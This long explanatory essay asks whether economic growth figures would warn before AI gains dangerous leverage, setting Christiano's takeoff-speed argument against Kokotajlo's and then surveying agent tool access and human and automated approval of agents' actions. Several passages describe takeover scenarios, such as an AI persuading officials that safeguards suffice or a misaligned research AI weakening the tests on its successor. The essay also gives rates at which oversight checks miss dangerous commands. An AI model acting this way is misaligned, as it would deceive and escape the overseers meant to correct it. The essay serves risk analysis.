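The biggest delay in AI's effect on GDP comes from firms reorganising to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson considered four explanations for why productivity growth was weak when AI was already impressive in demonstrations: the hopes for AI might be false, the statistics might miss the gains, a few firms might be taking the gains from others, or firms might need years to put the technology to work. They thought the last explanation accounted for most of the gap. Electrification is the usual precedent. Factories at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old layout. The big gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor.

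Reorganising can make productivity look worse for a while, a pattern the same three economists later called the productivity J-curve. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who settle 10,000 claims a month, and it takes ten of them off claims for two years to rebuild the process around AI. The firm now settles 9,000 claims a month with the same payroll, so its measured productivity is down 10%. The ten clerks are creating a valuable new way of working, but accountants mostly treat their wages as an ordinary expense. When the new process starts and 100 clerks settle 13,000 claims a month, measured productivity jumps by more than the clerks' current effort explains.

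Not everyone accepts that the gains are merely late. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Brynjolfsson, who expects the potential for massive productivity gains, with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that the tasks AI models were meant for could hardly yield very large ones. Both positions predict much the same small measured effects in 2026 but different effects later. Acemoglu's estimate covered the tasks that 2024 models were built to do, while newer models take on much longer jobs. The weakness of the delay argument is that its supporters can always ask for a few more years, but it can be tested by looking at what firms do in the meantime, such as retraining staff and redesigning processes. In a New York Fed survey, firms facing AI-related changes to jobs reported more retraining than dismissals, which fits the delay argument but does not prove it.

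The insurer's two years of rebuilding matter to the dispute over delegated authority because the AI agents get access near the beginning of the project, while the output arrives near the end. To test the new process, the ten clerks have to connect the agents to the claims database, and perhaps to the payment system. During those two years, the insurer's figures look like those of a firm that has gained nothing from AI. But the other 90 clerks are still settling claims the old way, so the insurer could remove the agents with little disruption, as the integration view predicts.

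### What the figures reveal about dependence

GDP and productivity data are decent evidence of how much the whole economy would lose if AI tools disappeared tomorrow. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the rough arithmetic above puts the loss at around 1% of output or less. Stopping data centre construction would be more painful, because builders, chip suppliers and investors depend on it for income. But an employer can withdraw an AI agent without cancelling a data centre, so the construction boom should not make agents harder to remove. The integration view's premise of low dependence holds for the typical American employer in 2026.

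AI adoption is highest in information services, finance, and professional and business services, according to 金融界. Firms in these industries look after other people's money, records and software. An average over all employers doesn't show how much these industries depend on AI, because it combines a bank that has rebuilt its fraud checks around AI with thousands of restaurants that have never used it.

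An economy can also depend heavily on something that makes up a small share of its output. Americans spend roughly 2% of GDP on electricity, but the loss from having none would be many times that, because almost nothing can replace it at short notice. Firms can still do without AI mainly because they have people who know how to do the work. The fall in hiring of young workers could change that. A firm that stops hiring junior programmers keeps its experienced staff, and its output may hardly change. Ten years later, it would have far fewer people able to take over from the AI system, and switching the system off would cause a loss much larger than its share of value added.

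Adoption surveys have a different gap. They ask whether and how often a firm uses AI, but seldom what the AI system is allowed to change. A company that has an agent update its servers once a month therefore counts as a light user, as does one whose marketing team occasionally asks a chatbot for slogans.

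## Judging whether economic growth would come before dangerous leverage

AI's small effect on output in 2026 would be reassuring if growth were certain to speed up before any AI system could take power from people. A government could then treat ordinary growth as a sign that it still had time. Paul Christiano made the best-known case for expecting growth to speed up first. He led alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the ends people intend) at OpenAI and helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Kokotajlo's essay against relying on GDP was partly a reply to him.

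### Christiano's argument from weaker AI

In his 2018 blog post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano discussed takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argued that extremely powerful AI will make world output grow much faster, and he thought growth was a good gauge of AI's other effects, including military advantage. But before anyone builds such AI, he argued, someone will build a less powerful version that could not double the economy in a year but might make it grow by 50%. He expected the gap between the two to last years.

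This argument depends largely on the profit motive. Suppose that in 2035 a company will sell a robot that can build a house in a day. A robot that took a month would probably go on sale earlier, say in 2032, and builders would buy it if it cost less than a human crew. By 2035 the slower robot would already have raised construction output. Christiano expected the same to happen across the economy.

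Christiano turned this into a test, quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today. Similarly, an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) would come before a two-year doubling (about 41%). Growth at these rates would be obvious. He called this path "slow takeoff". The name can mislead, because he expected weaker AI to change the economy well before superhuman AI arrived, whereas in a "fast" takeoff the economy changes little until superhuman AI arrives.

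The argument that growth would come first holds only if weaker AI stays on the market long enough for people to put it to use. If firms take five years to reorganise around a system and a far better one appears after one year, the weaker system will have barely changed the economy by the time the better one arrives.

### Precedents in the history of output

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, checked whether a takeoff faster than Christiano's slow takeoff would be unprecedented. It used estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of which come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, it calculated how long the economy had taken to double and whether any earlier doubling had taken at most four times as long.

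Before world output first doubled within a given period, it had usually already doubled within a period four times as long, but there are two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, and the records show no earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Those records are sparse, but at the earlier growth rate a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. This historical check mostly favours Christiano, although its corresponding author, Kokotajlo, was his main critic on the subject.

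Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* reaches a similar result with other data. Between 1100 and 1913, each doubling of world output took between a third and a half as long as the one before. The five doublings since then sped up less, and one took longer than the one before it. Christiano guessed in 2017 that each doubling on the way to powerful AI would take about half as long as the last. Davidson expects a couple of doublings to take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before. He also gives a chance of more than 20% that a doubling will take less than an eighth as long, which would take the world from doubling its output every 24 years to doubling it every three years or less.

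This is fair evidence that growth usually speeds up gradually, but weaker evidence about AI, because the older exception coincides with the start of farming, one of the few changes in history as large as the one Christiano had in mind. The figures for those millennia are also little better than guesses. A record of output cannot show whether people lost power before or after growth sped up.

### Kokotajlo's reply

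In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that faster economic growth and the point of no return require different sets of AI abilities, and that each follows its required abilities after its own delay.

| | AI gains the abilities needed | Delay before the effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 2028 | 6 years | 2034 |
| Point of no return | 2030 | 2 years | 2032 |

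In this example, AI becomes able to transform the economy two years before it becomes able to take power, but people still lose control before growth speeds up. If firms needed only one year to adopt it, growth would speed up in 2029 and people would have three years' warning. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects growth and loss of control to arrive together has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

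Kokotajlo is right that the order is uncertain, but that does not make either order more likely, as he concedes. He writes that the point of no return could come when growth speeds up, or years afterwards, and that the futures Christiano describes are plausible. By faster growth he means a conspicuous rate of around 9% a year or more. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that the point of no return would probably come first, and that most of the risk from AI lies in futures where it does. He supports this with a list of scenarios.

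AI might enable a political or military takeover before it produces major economic growth. The skills that win political struggles might be easier to develop than the skills needed to run a whole economy. New AI abilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and replacing workers across the economy requires AI that is cheaper than they are. But a single system advising a political faction could be worth $1 million a day to its backers, or $365 million a year, which is about a thousandth of 1% of US GDP. Takeover might also be quicker, since transforming an economy means designing products and building factories, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.

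An AI system might not need to take over anything visibly if it could neutralise the people who would stop it. In 2020 Kokotajlo described them as a small group of researchers whom the authorities already found easy to ignore. If a developer's safety method had failed, the system would only have to support the many respected people saying that it had worked. Christiano, whose view of this mechanism is now close to Kokotajlo's, described a related tactic in a November 2026 lecture. An AI system resisting a government could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. The public would struggle to tell whether the trouble came from the AI system or from a government abusing AI.

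In the hoarded technology scenario, rival superpowers keep their best AI research off the market, so growth stays ordinary although the means to raise it exist. Nothing in 2026 fully matches this, but commercial developers face a milder version of the choice because computers training new models can't serve customers. In the summary to *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an industry analyst, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes computing shifting from serving customers to training as self-improving AI draws near. The analyst also expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, and sales would understate what such companies could do.

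Some of Kokotajlo's scenarios don't require an ambitious AI system. A company or government that dismissed the risks might use its AI tools to win the argument about them. AI-written persuasion might damage public debate too badly for people to solve the problem. Or someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe. He thinks this could be easier than speeding up world economic growth, because dozens of actors could already cause a catastrophe but none could speed up growth.

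In the last of his main scenarios, developers use each generation of AI research tools to build better ones. By the time one generation has raised economic growth above its usual 3%, they have already used it to build several more, and at least one of those is able to end human control soon after it appears.

Kokotajlo also describes how people could lose control of AI while economic growth stayed flat. A government joins with a leading company, takes over the country's big computing centres and builds a human-level AI system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. A 2,000-hour working year would cost $20 million, so almost no employer would hire it. The system is bad at handling objects but good at science and at predicting people, and it persuades officials that their safeguards are adequate. By Christiano's test this takeoff would still count as slow, because output would later double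 in four years before it doubled in one, but that doubling would come too late to warn anybody.

In his opposite example, growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, but people have already been alarmed for years because weaker AI products were so profitable and small failures so frequent. So even if growth hasn't sped up, people may have had other warnings.

### European conquest as a precedent

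Kokotajlo uses the European empires as a historical case. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on roughly its old trend. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850, long after many of the conquered peoples had passed the point of no return.

A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the world total doesn't show what was happening in the leading countries. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by the standards of earlier millennia, then by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. The commenter suggested that, on a modern timescale, this resembles US output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with strange things clearly happening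 during the second doubling. Christiano's side expects something close to this pattern.

Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced country is a better guide than the world as a whole. He said he had picked 1700 because the change first became visible then, and that the point of no return had already passed. But he conceded that the case supported him less than he had thought.

The commenter's own figures support his argument more than either side of the exchange noted. The population of Spain, which conquered Mexico and Peru, grew by 0.11% a year before 1500 and 0.13% a year over the next two centuries, so even a careful observer of it would have noticed almost nothing. The conquered peoples had no such figures anyway. The safest lesson is that if output gives any warning about AI, the warning will probably appear in one country or industry years before it affects world totals.

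### Yudkowsky on markets and regulation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic, disputed Christiano's view in a long debate with him in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the disagreement to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson held the gradualist position that Christiano later adopted.

Much of the 2021 exchange was about how well markets work. Christiano assumes that if weaker AI could earn large profits, somebody would already have built and sold it, so a later system would improve only modestly on what people already used. Yudkowsky thinks people leave large opportunities unexploited for long periods, so a new system could suddenly be much better than anything in use. He also objected to the word "slow". Christiano had said that AI matters sooner on his view, but Yudkowsky pointed out that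 it matters sooner only relative to superhuman AI, and may matter later counting from today.

Kokotajlo added Yudkowsky's point about regulation to his essay as a further possibility. Rules and red tape might keep AI from transforming the economy until it was powerful enough to get round them. An AI system might design a good hospital in an afternoon, but the builders would still wait years for planning permission. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short online post, gives housing and medicine as industries where governments might block AI. Regulation therefore lengthens only one of Kokotajlo's two delays, the one before economic transformation, because a system seizing power would not seek official approval. Davidson describes the extreme case, in which regulation prevents almost any economic effect until a misaligned system suddenly disempowers humanity.

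There are two limits on how far regulation can delay growth without also delaying dangerous leverage. Large parts of the economy, such as software and advertising, need few permits, so useful AI should raise output there. Regulation also tends to hold back delegated authority along with growth, because a hospital that isn't allowed to use an AI system won't give it access to its records. If growth stays low for that reason, the low figure is evidence that hospitals have delegated little authority to AI, but not that software companies have stopped letting agents change their customers' systems.

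### Christiano's revised odds

Around the time of that exchange, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff (a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it) at about 30%, and Kokotajlo put it at about 85%. Christiano later raised his estimate to 40–50% in the comments on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, which argued that AI could improve steadily and still have no visible effect on GDP until just before it transformed the economy.

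He explained the threshold with a simple model in which AI can replace people in any task, so total output is people's output plus AI's. People's output stays at 100 while AI's triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | |
| 2 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

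Output first doubles within one year in year 6. It rose from 101 to 200 over the previous four years, and even slight growth in what people produce would make that a full doubling. An annual tripling of AI output is therefore roughly the dividing line. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, the one-year doubling would start when AI produced only a third as much as people. Total output would have grown by about a third over the previous four years, mostly in the last year.

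Christiano thought AI output was more than tripling each year when he wrote, which on this model alone would mean a fast takeoff. He expected several things to slow it. One is what economists call complementarity, meaning that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. If AI drafts a contract in a minute but a lawyer still needs an hour to check it, total output depends on the number of lawyers. He saw about a 30% chance that AI's trouble with long tasks would create enough complementarity to make takeoff clearly slow on its own. Computers and factories also take time to build. Another participant in the discussion thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but said they would consider slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about this.

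Takeoff could also be fast because developers might put half of their AI systems to work on AI research, where very few people work. AI would then speed up its own development once it could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions. Christiano concluded that takeoff would probably look fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending on how one valued AI research. Most of the probability he gave to fast takeoff was for cases near the dividing line between fast and slow, and he gave less than 10% to a sudden leap of the kind Yudkowsky's side had discussed.

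He thought the main question was how much AI would earn before it transformed the world. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how investors valued speculative AI companies. Revenue is a more practical test than waiting for world output to double, because revenue figures appear every quarter.

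Even in the slower version of the model, AI would be producing as much as the whole human workforce two years after growth reached 7%, which would leave little time to act. Growth of 7% would stand out in any rich country, but economists would need months to confirm it and longer to agree that AI was the cause.

### AI systems' authority over AI research

Growth figures would help least in the research scenario, where a developer uses its AI systems to improve its next AI systems and each generation does more of the work. This work needs no customers, and the developer sells nothing new while it happens, so GDP would record little of the gain. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, centers on whether this loop could run far on a fixed supply of computers.

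An AI system that leads research could have great authority, including choosing which experiments to run, writing the code that trains its successor and grading the successor's tests. If it were misaligned, it might pass its goals on to the next system or weaken the tests that would reveal them. It would need access only to one company's computers, regardless of how many agents elsewhere in the economy had payment rights.

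In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, so Claude's real authority depends on how often they overruled it. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If Claude had finished its 26% of the work instantly while people did the remaining 74% at their usual pace, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would have gone ten times as fast. The rise within six months is therefore more worrying than the level. In a revised filing for its public share offering, Anthropic warned that it might imminently meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193*. The warning is unusually specific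 for such filings, in which companies list remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits. OpenAI has also described AI speeding up its own work, while its chief scientist said he hoped the industry would slow down, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Kokotajlo works, moved its forecasts much earlier in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one developer, so the forecast depends heavily on that estimate. It also comes from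 people who already expected this scenario.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reported less favourable results the same month in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?". Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and marked the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference matters for Anthropic's figure because a model that overrates AI work could overstate how much of the research it led. Epoch's results may not fully apply to AI developers, though, because its tasks came from an organisation that writes analysis, while a developer's engineers can often check a result by running the code.

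Erdil gives a more general reason for doubt in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 Epoch AI essay written with Matthew Barnett. They argue that research contributes less to growth than AI companies suppose, and that doing a researcher's whole job takes most of the abilities that other jobs require. An AI system that could replace researchers entirely could then replace much of the workforce at about the same time, and the effect would show up in the economy. Christiano reached the same conclusion earlier by a different argument. However, Claude's share of Anthropic's research work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, while most American workers still did not use AI daily. The figures measure different things, but they suggest that AI use in a developer's research can be well ahead of its use in ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett's argument applies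 best to the research tasks AI would take over last, such as deciding what is worth studying, and Epoch's models did badly on those.

Erdil told Patel that a powerful research loop had a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040. That is a large change from 2025, when he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do virtually any intellectual task a person can) was three decades away.

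The gap between the two men matters less than it seems for someone deciding whether to rely on growth figures as a warning, because a warning sign that fails one time in five is a bad one, particularly if it fails in the most dangerous cases.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano has become much more worried. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. He meant loss of control, the most severe level of harm. In *Driverless* (2026), the journalist Paul Wells quotes his definition, in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in control and anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

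In *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slowed down. He thought even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could end up with abilities that people had little chance of controlling. His main short-term worry is the automation of AI development itself, according to longer quotations in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. These are one expert's judgements, and no published model produces them. They carry extra weight because Christiano had long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction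 warning* (2026).

US growth was 4.3% in the third quarter, far below the 19% a year needed to double output in four years. If a takeover happened in November 2029, just after a complete four-year doubling of world output, the doubling would have had to begin in November 2025. One year of that period has passed with growth of about 3%, so output would have to grow by about 25% a year for the next three years. A takeover within one year would leave no time for the doubling. Christiano's warning therefore implies a real chance that people lose control before growth passes his own test.

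That does not mean Christiano has abandoned the test. It compares only periods of growth, so output could still double in four years before it first doubled in one, even if the loss of control came before both. His revised odds already allowed nearly an even chance of a fast takeoff. A separate expectation of his is harder to reconcile with the warning. Kokotajlo's later review of his essay reports that, after they discussed it, Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, because companies would develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies. He could still consider that order more likely while thinking the reverse dangerous enough to act on. He now wants developers to stop improving their algorithms immediately, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, which suggests he doesn't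 think the world can wait for growth figures.

### Which premises hold for each level of harm

Christiano's first premise, that weaker AI comes before stronger AI, has held up well. For example, Claude led a small share of Anthropic's research before it led a larger one. His premise that people use AI where it is profitable is also right, although most firms still use it lightly. His weakest assumption is that each stage lasts long enough for its use to show up in output figures. He expected years between very powerful AI and extremely powerful AI, but evidence from inside AI developers suggests the gap could be months. Kokotajlo's central premise, that growth and the point of no return have separate delays, is sound. His claim that the point of no return will probably come first is much less certain, because it depends on how easily an AI system could defeat people who have their own capable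 AI tools.

For organisational loss, it hardly matters whether growth comes first, because the payroll agent can empty the furniture maker's account in a year of ordinary or record growth. Widespread disruption becomes more likely as adoption spreads, but output could rise several years after that risk does, just as the insurer connected its agents long before it settled more claims. Surveys of adoption and inventories of access would both show changes before GDP does.

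Whether growth would come before a loss of control depends on how AI systems gained power. If they gradually took over work in banks, factories and ministries, they would first need to be useful in all of those places. Their owners would earn money from them, so revenue and growth would probably rise before people had handed over enough to lose control for good. Ordinary growth in 2026 is some evidence that this is not far advanced. But if a system gained its abilities through research inside a single developer, and used them before the developer sold it to anyone, there would be no warning in growth figures. The risk would then depend on how much of the research AI systems lead, how much computing power they can direct, and whether the people supervising them could still tell that something had gone wrong.

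## Listing the access AI agents have been given

Growth figures would miss an AI system that gained power inside a single company, so anyone who wants earlier warning has to look at what AI systems can access. For one agent, this is manageable. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies in five countries, lists the model, tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows among an agent's parts. Most of an agent's access comes from its tools and data sources, which its owner can usually find in its settings. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a similar inspection of the code that runs an agent. Inspectors score how much impact the agent could have and how much oversight people keep, without running the code.

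### Six questions about one deployment

The answers to six questions describe most of an agent's access. Here are the answers for the payroll agent and for a hypothetical agent that writes code on a programmer's laptop.

| Question | Payroll agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | Timesheets, salaries and bank details | Every file on the laptop, including any saved passwords |
| What can it change? | The balance of a $3 million account | The laptop's files, the company's shared code and perhaps its live website |
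| Whose credentials does it use? | The payroll firm's | The programmer's own |
| Which of its actions can nobody undo? | A payment that the recipient has already withdrawn | Deleting data that has no backup, or publishing a secret |
| Who approves its actions? | Nobody, for routine wages | The programmer or an automated check |
| How many copies hold the same rights? | One for each client | One or more for each programmer |

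Permission to read data can be as harmful as permission to change it, because nobody can take back a customer list once an agent has posted it online. It matters whose credentials an agent uses, because an agent that borrows a programmer's password gets all of the programmer's rights, including many that its task doesn't require. The number of copies of an agent also matters, because the upper bound on total loss is the sum of the bounds for each grant of access.

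Software practitioners already ask some of these questions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, found that their decisions about permissions depended on the scope of the access, the risk, the task and the environment, and that they cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what the agent had done. But they understood agents mainly through what they could see, and how closely they watched depended partly on time and fatigue. An owner who answers the six questions from memory will probably leave things out.

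Nobody publishes the six answers for a whole economy. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, describes agents as increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments, but the counts that companies release mostly describe staff and projects. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) collects several of these counts. At the American bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on an internal platform. At DBS, a Singapore bank, agents draft credit assessments of companies for about 1,500 employees. The payments company Stripe accepts more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week, after people review them. These agents clearly do important work, but the figures don't show what each agent may change, or how often a banker or reviewer rejects its work.

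### Stein's count of agent tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what agents can read and change. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied tools that connect AI agents to other software through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A developer who wants agents to use a calendar, for example, publishes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools. Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clear descriptions left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

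Stein divided the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, as a ticket search does. Reasoning tools analyse it. Action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. An AI model sorted the tools, and the 14 people who checked samples agreed with 81% of its labels.

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The increase reflects what people installed more than what developers published, since only 36% of the tools in the collection are action tools and about half are perception tools. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

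General-purpose tools make an inventory much harder to read. A tool that moves the mouse and types can do almost anything its user can do on the same computer, so a single line in the inventory may cover email, online banking and the company's customer records. By contrast, the purpose and limit of a tool that sends cryptocurrency from one wallet are obvious. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads included the ability to act.

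Software development and other IT tasks account for 67% of the tools in the collection, and the servers that mainly offer these tools account for 90% of downloads. Finance, business management and customer service together account for 18% of tools but only 5% of server downloads. This fits the integration view, because programmers can easily test an agent's work before they rely on it. But other services run on software, so an agent that only edits code may still be able to stop a shop's tills from working.

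Stein also estimated how much was at stake, using a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people, money or reputations. Most action tools support occupations in the middle of that scale, such as administering computer systems. Tools for more consequential occupations usually handle the less consequential parts of the job. Medical tools process images, for example, but do not authorise prescriptions. Private tools may go further, and Stein treats the public collection as a lower bound.

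Finance is the exception, with far more action tools than its place on the scale would predict. The number of public servers that could make payments grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Over the same period, the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold, from 4,888 to roughly 177,000. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but the ability to make payments seems to have spread about as fast as everything else. Stein also found a trend towards tools that pay in cryptocurrency, which is more worrying than the overall growth because a payer has less chance of reversing a mistake.

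### Downloads, actions and permissions

A download shows that a person or an automated process installed a server, but not how often an agent then used it, which could be 10,000 times or never. A company that sets up a fresh virtual computer for every test may install the same server hundreds of times a day. Download counts also miss servers that run remotely, copies that companies keep internally and connections built into chatbots. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, and warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

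The 65% also depends on how Stein counted. Download counts are available only for whole servers, so the calculation treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers nine tools for changing files and one for reading them, each download counts as nine action uses and one perception use, even if the agent reads a hundred files for each one it changes. The figure therefore does not mean that 65% of agents' tool use changes anything.

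Installing a tool does not grant much authority by itself. A payment tool needs a credential and an account with money in it, and the count is the same whether that account holds $5 or $3 million. Stein's data show which abilities developers are adding to agents, so they are probably most useful as an early sign of where authority will go next. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein ran the project alongside work with the Bank of England, which has an interest in spotting payment tools for agents before they become common.

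### Anthropic's sample of actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) comes closer to counting actions. It analyzes 998,481 tool calls, each a single request by an agent to use a tool. The researchers drew the calls at random from the service other companies use to build products on Claude, and had Claude judge each one from its context. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain steps. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

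In a sample of about one million calls, 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible actions, and 20%, or about 200,000, had no apparent safeguard. The sample covers only part of Anthropic's traffic, and other companies' agents add more. At the same rate, agents on a platform that handled 10 million calls a day would take 80,000 irreversible actions daily.

The share of tasks that include an irreversible action can be much higher than the share of actions that are irreversible. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and they occurred at random, a task of 100 actions would include at least one 55% of the time (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In reality they don't occur at random. A coding agent might edit files 200 times and then release the finished product once, so every such task would include an irreversible action, even though the release is only about 0.5% of the agent's actions. Anthropic notes that its sample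 overrepresents deployments like this, which make many calls in a row.

Most of the 8,000 actions were probably trivial, though. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which nobody can unsend but rarely does harm. If all 8,000 were careless emails that cost their senders $50 each, the total would be $400,000, while one bad transfer by the payroll agent could cost $3 million. Some reversible actions are also expensive. An engineer can correct a wrong server setting in a minute, but it may already have closed an online shop for the afternoon. A count of irreversible actions is a poor measure of danger unless someone also records how much each action could affect.

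Claude also scored each action for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. The riskiest groups of actions included moving reactive chemicals around laboratories, at 4.8, and retrieving patients' medical records, at 4.4. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which seems low for an activity that can lose all the money in an account. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects many of the riskiest actions were safety tests. It left out groups of actions that only a few customers' agents performed. This protects privacy but excludes the unusual deployments most relevant to the risk of a rare disaster.

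### How much human approval achieves

Anthropic's researchers also treat the 73% figure as an upper bound, because when they checked Claude's judgements by hand, they found that it sometimes detected a person where there was none. People were involved less often in harder work. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions a computer can run.

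People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Among new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be tested, but a poor way to supervise payments, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

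Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks. To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command. It was refused by 143 testers (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests.

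An automated check that Anthropic built blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic has an interest in that result, since the check lets its customers' agents work for longer. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment, so a programmer guarding a real project might read more carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an independent experiment in which people did better than Anthropic's testers. Participants who had to approve steps as they came up allowed 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what they had requested, about 40%. They met several such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which probably explains some of the difference. In either case, a person's approval of an agent's actions does not show that the person would stop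 a bad one.

Developers are now handing the job of approving agents' actions to software. Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps on those plans. Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, also uses an AI reviewer by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, write that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and interrupts about 7% of conversations. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, thinks automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

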